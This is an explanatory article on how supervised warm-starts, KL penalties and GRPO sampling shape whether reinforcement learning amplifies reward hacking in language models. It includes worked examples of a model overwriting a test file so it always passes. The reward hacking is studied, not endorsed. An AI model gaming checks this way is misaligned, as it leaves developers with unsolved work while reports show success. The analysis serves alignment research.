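# How supervised warm-starts shape what reinforcement learning amplifies

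## What a supervised warm-start is and how reinforcement learning builds on it

A supervised warm-start is a training stage in which a language model learns to reproduce example answers, so that reinforcement learning (RL) has a workable model to start from. In the RL stage that follows, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. A model may find a way to score well without doing the task, and RL then strengthens that behavior too. Researchers disagree about how much the example answers determine what RL will strengthen.

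### The order of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Some developers add a "mid-training" phase on more selective data. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's account of a model for consumer hardware, describes two such phases, the second with many examples of tool use.

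In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers pair prompts with answers and adjust the model's weights to make each answer more probable given its prompt. For a prompt q and an example answer with tokens o₁, o₂ and so on, training minimises −Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁…oₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model gives to the next token of the example. The model generates no text of its own during SFT. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique of learning from an expert's demonstrations without a reward, and contrasts SFT with RL, in which a model learns from its own generations. The "expert" is often another model, and training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation.

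RL needs a score for each answer, which commonly comes from a reward model or an automatic check. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and developers train the reward model to predict their preferences. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a check such as a test suite. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed RL runs, that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement against a program. The choice between RLHF and RLVR usually depends on the task. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, test cases suffice where answers are easy to verify, while tasks that are hard to verify have traditionally required RLHF. For those tasks, DeepSeek has since replaced the conventional reward model with a language model that scores answers against written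 criteria.

Training is rarely just one SFT stage followed by one RL stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model that went through SFT, RL, more SFT and then more RL. Meta added a stage of on-policy distillation between SFT and RL, in which a teacher model scores the student's own text token by token. DeepSeek-V4's training ends with this kind of distillation, which merges more than ten specialist models that each had their own SFT and RL. A warm-start is therefore any SFT stage that prepares a model for a later RL stage. The starting policy is the model at the moment RL begins, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers.

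### Why developers do not start with RL at once

Some models are trained without a supervised warm-start. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit exploration. This worked, but the base model could already solve 15.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition, so RL had successes to build on. The resulting model wrote text that was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first collected thousands of "cold-start" examples in a conversational style to fine-tune the model on before RL.

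Teaching the model an output format is the simplest reason for a warm-start and perhaps the most common. An automatic check has to find the answer before it can score it. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) calls its SFT stage a format warm start, because the base model did not reliably produce the tags that separate the reasoning from the final answer. Tool use is more demanding, because a search agent has to write valid commands over several turns before it can succeed at all. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a study of agents that choose among tools, reward stayed near zero when RL was run without SFT.

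Both reflect RL's need for some successes. Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, point out that when every attempt at a task fails, all the scores are equal, so RL has nothing to compare. A warm-start can fix this without producing a good model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a cold start after which the model could "occasionally" produce the desired mixture of reasoning and tool calls, and treats that as a sufficient basis for RL.

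### A coding task with a loophole

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which the difference between scoring well and doing the task is easy to see. The model must combine given numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The problem is in one Python file and the test that checks the solution is in another. The model can edit both files, so it can either write a correct expression or rewrite the test to always return "True".

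The proxy reward is the score used in training, which here is 1 if the test file returns "True" and 0 otherwise. The true reward measures what the designers wanted, which is a valid expression that hits the original problem's target. Khalifa and colleagues could compute both exactly, and kept the true reward out of training. Reward hacking is earning proxy reward without doing the intended task, and an exploit is a particular way of doing so, such as overwriting the test. The hack rate is the share of sampled answers that use an exploit. Onset is the training step at which the hack rate passes a stated threshold, such as 50%.

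Other definitions apply to whole policies rather than to single answers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term "reward hacking" for a policy that earns less true reward than a base policy after being optimised for the proxy. Suppose a model overwrites the test in 5% of its answers but solves far more problems than it did before RL. It is hacking if answers are judged singly, but not by the standard of *Correlated Proxies*. The hack rate, meaning the share of answers that hack, is more useful for tracking an exploit through training because it can reveal the exploit while overall performance is still rising.

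### One step of RL

Much current work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically similar in size to the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead estimates this from the rewards for the model's other attempts at the same question.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the problem with target 22. Two contain a correct expression, one overwrites the test, and five fail. The test file gives the first three a score of 1 and the others 0, so the group's average is 0.375. Subtracting this average from an answer's score gives its advantage, which is +0.625 for each passing answer and −0.375 for each failing one. The answer that overwrites the test therefore gets the same advantage as the two correct answers. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation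 of the group's scores, while DeepSeek-V3.2 only subtracts the average. The algorithm then changes the weights to raise the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lower it for the rest, with a limit on how much any one update can gain from a large change in probability.

If all eight answers had failed, or all eight had passed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Larger groups make such ties less likely and give a better estimate of the average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods, because an answer's value depends entirely on the other answers in its group. DeepSeekMath used 64 samples per prompt, and R1-Zero used 16.

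The model being trained generated all the answers in the group. This is the central difference from SFT, which can raise the probability of an answer the model would hardly ever have written. In RL, an answer that isn't sampled receives no score, so the reward does not directly make it more likely, however well it would have scored. An answer that is sampled and reinforced becomes more likely to appear in the next group, where it can be reinforced again.

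The sampled answers may come from a slightly older version of the model under training. R1-Zero's training, for example, generated 8,192 answers at a time and made sixteen updates from them before sampling again. Although RL learns only from sampled answers, it also changes the probability of others, because all answers depend on the same weights. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that a push towards correct answers can, in some conditions, favour hacks even more.

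### How tightly training holds to the starting policy

Many RL runs include a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the trained model's distribution over answers moves away from that of a fixed model, the reference policy. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger penalty weight β holds the model closer to the reference. The reference is usually the model produced by SFT, so the warm-start is both where RL begins and what the penalty pulls the model back toward.

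The strength of the penalty, β, varies in practice. DeepSeekMath set it to 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1 to 0.001. The R1 runs also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which slows drift but does not tie the final model to the original one. DeepSeek-V3.2 reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. An argument that relies on the penalty may therefore not apply well to a pipeline that barely uses one.

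### Three ways a warm-start can matter

A warm-start can make an exploit likely. If some of the example answers overwrite tests, SFT teaches the model to do the same. Such examples can enter by accident because developers commonly choose a teacher's answers by score, and an exploit that earns the proxy reward also passes a filter based on that reward. Meta kept trajectories from the teacher's own RL runs whose reward exceeded a threshold. Khalifa and colleagues kept every teacher answer that passed the test, and about 1.2% of those were hacks. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports reward hacking when RL began from scratch or from an early SFT checkpoint, so skipping or shortening the warm-start doesn't guarantee that RL will avoid it.

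A warm-start can also leave a model knowing about an exploit but unlikely to use it. The model may have read that test files can be overwritten, and be able to explain how, yet almost never do it when asked to solve a problem. The prompts in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) illustrate the difference between knowledge and inclination. A neutral version only describes the exploits as things language models have done during RL, while other versions add a request to use them or a warning against them. A low rate is less reassuring in a longer run. EleutherAI, a research group working on estimates of very small hack rates, proposes comparing the rate with the total number of answers a run will sample. R1-Zero's training sampled about 5.3 million answers, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per answer would turn up about five times even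 if RL never reinforced it.

Finally, a warm-start can change how varied the samples are without teaching any exploit. Variety is usually measured by token entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of one bit, and a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.08. When entropy is low, the answers in a group resemble one another and tend to receive the same score. *WinDOM* (2026), which studies models that operate graphical interfaces, reports both effects after a long warm-start. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that much of the loss of variety in one line of models occurred during SFT, before any RL. Meta trained for only about one pass over each SFT dataset, partly to preserve entropy. Low variety could make reward hacking more or less likely,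 because the model is less likely to find an exploit but also less likely to find a better honest method.

Entropy is distinct from calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model that gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers gets about eighty of them right. A low-entropy model can be well calibrated, but only if its most probable answers are usually correct.

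### Outcome or speed

Two warm-starts of the same model might overwrite the test at different rates, one in 1 of every 100 answers and the other in 1 of every 100,000. If both end up overwriting it in nearly every answer after the same RL, and differ only in when this happens, the starting policy affected only how quickly they got there. But if the second learns honest arithmetic and keeps to it however long training continues, the starting policy determined the outcome.

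The distinction between speed and outcome is harder to draw in a real run than in theory. Because training stops at some point, an exploit that would have taken over later looks the same as one that never would have. Speed can also affect the outcome. If the model learns to solve every problem honestly before it has sampled the exploit, every attempt in each group passes, all advantages are zero, and the exploit can no longer earn more reward than honest solutions.

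Mathematical theory lets us derive exactly what follows from a set of assumptions, but those assumptions may exclude the effect we want to study. Moya and colleagues, for example, treat training as a smooth flow without sampling noise, which makes the analysis tractable but leaves out the role of chance in finding a rare exploit. Measurements of ordinary training runs can show whether a higher initial hack rate goes with an earlier onset of hacking, but they can't easily establish causation, because models with different hack rates tend to also differ in size and pretraining.

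Experiments that alter the supervised stage give better evidence about causes. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, kept the SFT set at 2,000 examples and replaced honest answers with hacks, so the size of the dataset could not explain a difference in what RL did later. However, such experiments mostly use small models and loopholes planted by the experimenters. Developers' records cover training at full scale, but usually lack a second run that differs only in the warm-start. Even *Olmo 3* (2025), an unusually open release that includes models trained with SFT and models trained by RL straight from the base, does not isolate the effect of the warm-start, because the models with SFT also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, before RL began.

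## Theory of the end point: how the KL penalty ties the trained model to its starting policy

If RL fully maximises an objective that includes a KL penalty, a short formula gives the final probability of each answer from its reward and its probability before RL. In this idealised case, the starting policy affects the outcome of training as well as its speed. The size of this effect depends on the penalty weight β and on whether the model could already produce honest answers.

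### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference policy writes it, and π(y) the probability that the trained model does. Training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. To find the best π, define a new distribution

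π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Put this in place of r(y) in the objective, and the reference terms cancel, leaving

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never above zero and equals zero only when π is π*, so π* is the only optimum. Statisticians call π* an exponential tilt of the reference. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use it as a simplified model of post-training in general, though their β is the inverse of the one here.

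Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

If the two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and RL leaves their ratio unchanged. An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward, because any policy that used it would have infinite KL divergence from the reference. Language models give almost every text some probability, so in practice an exploit's reference probability has to be small enough that the exponential doesn't make the exploit common.

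### A worked example

In a coding problem like those in *Countdown-Code*, a correct expression and an overwritten test both score 1, and everything else scores 0. With β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,026. If 20% of the reference policy's answers are correct, 0.1% are hacks and 79.9% fail, multiplying the first two by 22,026 gives weights of 4,405 for correct answers and 22 for hacks. Failures keep a weight of about 0.8. Hacks therefore make up 22/4,428, or about 0.5%, of the trained policy's answers. The table gives this case and four others.

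| Correct before RL | Hacks before RL | β | Correct at the optimum | Hacks at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.1% |
| none | 0.1% | 0.1 | none | 95.7% |
| none | one in a million | 0.1 | none | 2.2% |
| none | one in a million | 0.05 | none | 99.8% |

In the first case, the ratio of correct answers to hacks is 200 to 1 both before and after RL. Hacks still become five times as common because RL nearly eliminates failed answers. If the model never produces a correct answer, hacks grow from the same 0.1% to nearly 96%. A hack that starts at one in a million reaches only about 2% in that case, but halving β raises it to 99.8%.

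The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the overall hack rate depends heavily on the problems the model cannot solve. If 90% of the prompts resemble the first row and 10% the third, hacks make up about 10% of all final answers, nearly all of them on the unsolved problems. A warm-start can therefore reduce hacking even if it leaves the exploit's starting probability unchanged. In that case, raising the starting share of correct answers on a problem from zero to 1% lowers its final hack rate from 96% to 9%.

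This protection weakens if the exploit scores higher than honest work, which can happen with a reward model but not with a pass-or-fail check. If a hack in the first case scores 1.5 while a correct answer still scores 1, the extra half point multiplies the hack's relative probability by exp(5), or about 148. The 200-to-1 ratio then shrinks to about 1.3 to 1, and the share of hacks ends near 43%.

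### How weak a penalty lets a hack take over

Consider again a problem that the model cannot solve honestly, and let p be the total reference probability of all hacks. Hacks and failures end equally common when p · exp(1/β) = 1 − p. This gives a break-even weight of β = 1/ln((1 − p)/p), which for small p is almost exactly

β = 1/ln(1/p).

Below this weight, hacks become the majority. This happens because a model that always hacks gains about 1 in reward and has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference, so always hacking raises the objective when β ln(1/p) is less than 1.

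The break-even weight is 0.145 for a one-in-a-thousand hack, 0.072 for one in a million and 0.048 for one in a billion. Making a one-in-a-thousand hack a million times rarer therefore lowers its break-even weight by only a factor of three. DeepSeekMath's weight of 0.04 is the break-even weight for a hack of about one in 72 billion, and DeepSeek-R1's 0.001 is the break-even weight for one of about one in 10⁴³⁴. At weights like these, the penalty gives almost no protection on a problem where only hacks earn reward.

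These figures assume scores of 0 and 1. Since only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. The original GRPO also divides rewards by each group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 64 succeeds, its advantage is then about 7.9 instead of 0.98, which makes the penalty relatively weaker when successes are rare.

Dandapanthula and colleagues reach the same break-even point in a model of a flawed judge. Their base model usually writes a good answer, but writes one of many bad answers with total probability ε. The judge scores a bad answer γ higher than a good one, though it is truly worth 1 less. In the notation used here, the trained model writes bad answers more often than good ones once β falls below γ/ln((1 − ε)/ε). Yet the judge looks accurate before training, with a mean squared error of only 0.004 on the base model's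 answers when ε = 0.001 and γ = 1.

Finding such errors by checking more of the base model's answers is expensive, because bad answers are rare and the sample must be large enough to include them. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead have experts label answers drawn from a distribution that gives more weight to those RL might later make common. On clinical notes and in a controlled test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with labels on the base model's own answers did not.

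### A limit on the change but not on its direction

The tilt describes only a finished run. Moya and colleagues derive a weaker result that holds throughout training, provided training follows the exact gradient from the reference policy. Exact gradient ascent never lowers the penalised objective, so at any moment the reward gained must be at least β times the KL divergence. With a pass-or-fail check the average reward cannot exceed 1. If the check accepts a share a of the answers at the start, then

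KL ≤ (1 − a)/β.

By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the probability of hacking can differ from its reference value by at most √(KL/2). A model that rarely hacks at the start and stays very close to the reference must therefore still hack rarely.

At common penalty weights, this limit is too loose to be useful. With 20% of answers accepted at the start and β = 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of up to 8 and a change in hack probability of up to 2, but no probability can change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most ten percentage points would take a β of 40. At that β, RL would hardly train the model, because a reward of 1 would raise an answer's relative probability by only 2.5%.

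The limit also applies equally to correct answers and hacks, because a penalty that depends only on the two policies contains no information about which accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove this by imagining a second world in which the accepted answers swap labels, so that the correct ones are hacks and the hacks are correct. The check gives the same scores in both worlds, so training makes the same updates, and an update that reduces hacks in one world reduces correct answers in the other. Therefore, no method that uses only the check's scores can guarantee in both worlds that it will reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers.

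Pulling the model toward the reference can even increase hacking if the model's ratio of correct answers to hacks is now higher than the reference's. Moya and colleagues give an example with a related penalty, which keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted answers near its reference value. Guaranteeing improvement requires outside information about correctness, such as human audits of accepted answers.

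### Measuring success against the reference

*Correlated Proxies* supplies that information by assuming that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the base policy's behaviour. It also compares the trained policy's true reward with the base policy's. In RLHF the base policy is the SFT model, so the warm-start sets the standard for that comparison. The same final model could count as hacking if it started from a strong SFT model and as an improvement if it started from a weak one.

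The definition leads to a guarantee:

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence also measures the distance between policies and equals the average of π/π_base − 1 over the trained policy's behaviour. If the right-hand side is positive, true reward has risen.

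In the worked example with 20% correct answers and 0.1% hacks, r is 0.997 and the χ² divergence at the optimum is about 4.0. The inequality then guarantees that at least 93.7% of the final answers are correct, and the actual figure is 99.5%. The inequality is less useful for a problem that the model never solves. True reward is zero for every answer to such a problem, so the correlation is undefined and the true reward cannot fall. Even a 96% hack rate would not count as reward hacking under this definition.

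The χ² divergence penalises increases in rare answers far more than the KL divergence does. When a hack's probability rises from one in a million to 2.2%, the KL divergence grows by about 0.2 and the χ² divergence by more than 460. *Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends penalising χ². It also recommends comparing the situations that two policies reach as well as their choices in each situation, because small changes in each choice can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by the usual measure, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. For such tasks, almost no penalty on individual choices can guarantee that true reward won't fall. The distinction between situations and choices applies to agents that use tools over many turns, but disappears when a model gives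 a single answer to a prompt.

In the RLHF experiment, a large reward model stood in for true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The SFT model scored 16.37 on the large model, and unpenalised RL cut this to 9.16. RL with a KL penalty reached 16.81 and RL with a χ² penalty reached 16.94, both slightly above the starting score. The penalty weight for each method was chosen to maximise true reward, which a developer could not normally measure.

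### Rewards without a ceiling

In all the cases so far, the exploit's reward is limited. A learned reward model may have no maximum score, and then the outcome depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. In the paper, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct), and light-tailed otherwise.

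With heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference in KL divergence. The policy gives rewards above some large t a probability of about 1/t, which adds about 1 to the average. If the reference probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the policy raises that probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. At t = 1,000,000 the average gain is the same, but the divergence is only about 0.00003. If the reference probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay near 1 however large t became.

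Kwa and colleagues extend this result to language-model policies. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is light-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no more utility than the base model. The tilt formula does not apply in this case, because Z is infinite for every β and the penalised objective has no maximum. If both error and utility are light-tailed, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain in reward. If they are also independent, and utility has no upper limit, the utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as β shrinks.

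To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger one's rewards looked approximately normal, which implies light tails. Its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Giving the highest-scoring text as 1% of answers would have added about 13 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the average reward, whereas heavy tails allow large gains in reward with little added divergence.

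Another example from Kwa and colleagues shows that light tails alone do not make optimisation safe. True utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has random errors only where utility lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of utility, yet selecting for higher and higher proxy scores drives expected utility to zero, because the highest scores come from large errors on mediocre answers. They suspect that this kind of dependence between error and utility explains why true reward has fallen in measured RLHF runs. A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail check, rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it does not stop an equally rewarded hack from taking over, as in the worked example.

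### When the reference only imitates people

The KL penalty is reassuring if the reference policy can be trusted. After SFT, the reference is a model trained to imitate demonstrators, and it may do things they never would. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) begin by showing that staying close to the imitator does not guarantee staying close to the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators never take some action, but the imitator gives it a small probability. The imitator is still close to the demonstrators by one measure, and a trained model identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it. But the trained model's KL divergence from the demonstrators is infinite, because it gives some probability to an action they never take.

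Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, with more weight on shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event E, then predicts whatever earns near-maximal reward. The variant takes a limited number of extra bits, Δ, to describe, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. Data from before E cannot change this ratio, because both make the same predictions until then. When E happens, the imitator must therefore still give reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), which is about one in a million if Δ is 20 bits. RL can then switch to that behaviour with a KL divergence of only about Δ bits from the imitator.

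Extra demonstrations help little. They can only make new events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly. This implies that honest demonstrations in a warm-start cannot be relied on to reduce an exploit's probability to zero in situations unlike those they cover. However, real networks are not ideal imitators, so the theorem does not establish the size of that probability in any particular model.

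Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They used RL to train one copy as a teacher talking to a student, played by another copy. The teacher was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They first tried an ordinary KL penalty but had trouble setting its weight. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They therefore set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) on the KL divergence over the whole conversation.

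With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. After the first few silences, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added little to the divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy also moved toward silence, but less successfully. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. Another language model compared conversations and rated the base model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The experiment confirms that RL can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator makes too likely. It doesn't test whether the highest-reward strategies are generally simple, which the theorem also requires.

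Their proposed solution is a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With high probability, the set contains the true hypothesis, in which case no action is more likely under the imitator than under the demonstrator. A policy that stays close to this imitator would therefore stay at least as close to the demonstrator. The lowest probabilities add up to less than one, so the system would sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting. Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator for a language model. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, explore a different approach, in which the agent treats a very large negative reward as possible and so avoids unfamiliar strategies once it is already doing well.

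### Resetting the reference

Some pipelines periodically replace the reference with the current model, as DeepSeek-R1's did every 400 steps. If each stage reaches its optimum, the first multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and after k stages

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k r(y)/β).

This is the optimum of a single run with penalty weight β/k. In the worked example, a second stage at β = 0.1 would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million hack from 2.2% to 99.8%, just as halving β did. The probability ratios between equally rewarded answers still stay the same after any number of resets.

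In theory, then, resets should do no better than a smaller β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the two on summaries of Reddit posts in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of true reward. After about five resets, a one-billion-parameter model trained with β = 0.3 and resets every 200 steps should have matched one trained at a constant β = 0.06. Its proxy reward did roughly match by then, but its gold reward was clearly higher. Resets also did better than every constant β in the comparison and better than a schedule that lowered β according to the formula.

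| Model and task | Win rate, KL penalty | Win rate, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, summaries | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, instructions | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, instructions | 52.8% | 49.2% |

The table compares each method's answers with reference answers. Resets helped greatly on three of the four summarization models but not on general instructions, where a tuned KL penalty did slightly better on the two larger models. Ackermann and colleagues think resets help because further training, after the reward levels off in each stage, moves the model to flatter regions, where small changes in its weights matter less and the reward model makes fewer errors on its answers. Their proof assumes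 continuous actions, which language models don't have, but sharpness and reward-model error fell together in one summarization run. The matched runs are good evidence that two procedures with the same theoretical optimum can produce models of different quality.

### What the formula assumes

The tilt formula requires a fixed reference, exact KL divergence and complete optimisation. Resetting the reference breaks the first condition, but the formula can accommodate this. The second condition fails because training code estimates the divergence from sampled answers, and a batch without the exploit contains almost no information about how much the exploit's probability has changed.

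Complete optimisation is the most doubtful condition. A one-in-a-million hack can reach 99.8% only if the model samples it during the run, which depends on the path of training. In the formula, each prompt also reaches its optimum independently. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an exploit learned on unsolvable problems may spread to problems the model could have solved honestly. The final hack rate on the easy problems could then be far above the 0.5% in the worked example.

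Some developers now drop the KL penalty for tasks with automatic checks. For any β above zero, however small, the tilt preserves the starting ratio of correct answers to equally rewarded hacks. At β = 0, every mixture of the two earns the maximum reward, so the objective no longer favours the starting ratio. The final mixture then depends entirely on the path training takes.

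## Theory of the path: how a rare exploit is sampled and reinforced

RL can directly strengthen an exploit only when the model samples it and it scores above its group's average. The starting policy affects both conditions, but so do chance and the run's settings.

### The chance of sampling an exploit

Suppose a model hacks in 0.09% of its answers, the rate of one small model on coding problems before RL. If the answers are independent, a group of n contains at least one hack with probability 1 − 0.9991ⁿ, which is about 1.4% for a group of 16 and 5.6% for a group of 64. But a training step uses many groups. With 16 groups of 16 answers, about 21% of steps include a hack, and the chance of sampling at least one hack within ten steps is 90%.

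These figures assume that hacks are equally likely on every problem. If they all came from 1% of the problems, the model would hack in 9% of its answers to those problems, and a group of 16 answers to one of them would contain at least one hack 78% of the time.

A much rarer exploit may never appear. If its rate is one in a million, there is a 77% chance that 1,000 steps of this size never sample it. Two runs from the same starting policy could then end differently by chance.

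Even when the model does sample an exploit now and then, most updates happen without it. Let a be the share of answers that pass the check and h the share that are hacks. A group contains both passes and failures, but no hack, with probability

(1 − h)ⁿ − (a − h)ⁿ − (1 − a)ⁿ.

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how often a group produces an update without including a rare correct answer. The formula applies equally to hacks because it depends only on which answers pass. If 20% of answers are correct and 0.09% are hacks, groups with both correct and failing answers but no hack make up 32% of groups of two, 96% of groups of 16, 94% of groups of 64 and 40% of groups of 1,024. In a simplified model that gives each answer its own adjustable parameter, Plyusov and colleagues show that updates from such groups can reduce the probability of passing answers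 that were not sampled. Honest successes can therefore make an exploit rarer before the model first samples it.

Sampling an exploit once may not be enough to reinforce it either. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compares the probabilities of correct answers before and after GRPO, using samples from the first 800 training problems. The rarest correct answers in a group almost never became more likely. This suggests that an exploit may gain little probability when it appears alongside more common passing answers. The comparison tracks exact texts, though, and a model can write the same exploit in many ways.

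### Why hard problems favour exploits

How strongly GRPO reinforces a hack depends on how many other answers in its group pass. If k of n answers pass and the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, each passing answer has an advantage of √((n − k)/k). A lone hack among 15 failures therefore has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. If the group has eight correct answers, one hack and seven failures, the hack's advantage is √(7/9), or about 0.9. If the other 15 answers are all correct, its advantage is zero.

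When every other answer fails, the hack is also the only answer that the update makes more likely. In the group with eight correct answers, those eight together get eight times as much reinforcement as the hack. Versions of GRPO that only subtract the average reward, such as DeepSeek-V3.2's, narrow the gap between the two groups but do not remove it. The hack's advantage is then 0.94 when every other answer fails and 0.44 when eight others are correct.

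If a model never solves a problem honestly but hacks it in 0.09% of attempts, 98.6% of groups of 16 contain only failures and provide no learning signal. The other 1.4% reinforce only the hack. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call groups with identical scores "silent" and calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples more, so every group that remains for a problem the model cannot solve honestly contains a hack.

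A simple case shows how long an exploit takes to spread. Suppose that only hacks can pass, and that one parameter θ sets their probability p through the logistic function. While p is far below 1/n, a group contains one hack with probability of about np. Bay and Yearick show that such a group changes θ by √(n − 1)/n times the learning rate, so the average change is proportional to p√(n − 1). Because a small change in θ changes p by about p times as much, p grows at a rate proportional to p²√(n − 1). For a hack that starts at probability p₀, the number of steps until it becomes common is then roughly proportional to

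1 / (learning rate × p₀ × √(n − 1)).

Making the hack ten times rarer multiplies the time it takes to spread by ten, while going from groups of 16 to groups of 64 halves that time. The starting rate affects the end point much less. Going from a one-in-a-thousand hack to a one-in-a-million hack makes it spread a thousand times more slowly, but only halves the penalty weight at which hacks become the majority. A warm-start that makes an exploit rarer may therefore do more to delay it than to prevent it. This calculation ignores learning from other problems, which can make the exploit spread much faster or make it rarer again.

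### When hacks gain on correct answers

On problems that the model can sometimes solve, hacks compete with correct answers. Moya and colleagues analyse this competition in their noise-free model of training. They assume a pass-or-fail check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p now be the share of all answers that pass, and q the share of passing answers that are hacks. The log-odds of hacks against correct answers are

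z = ln(probability of a hack / probability of a correct answer).

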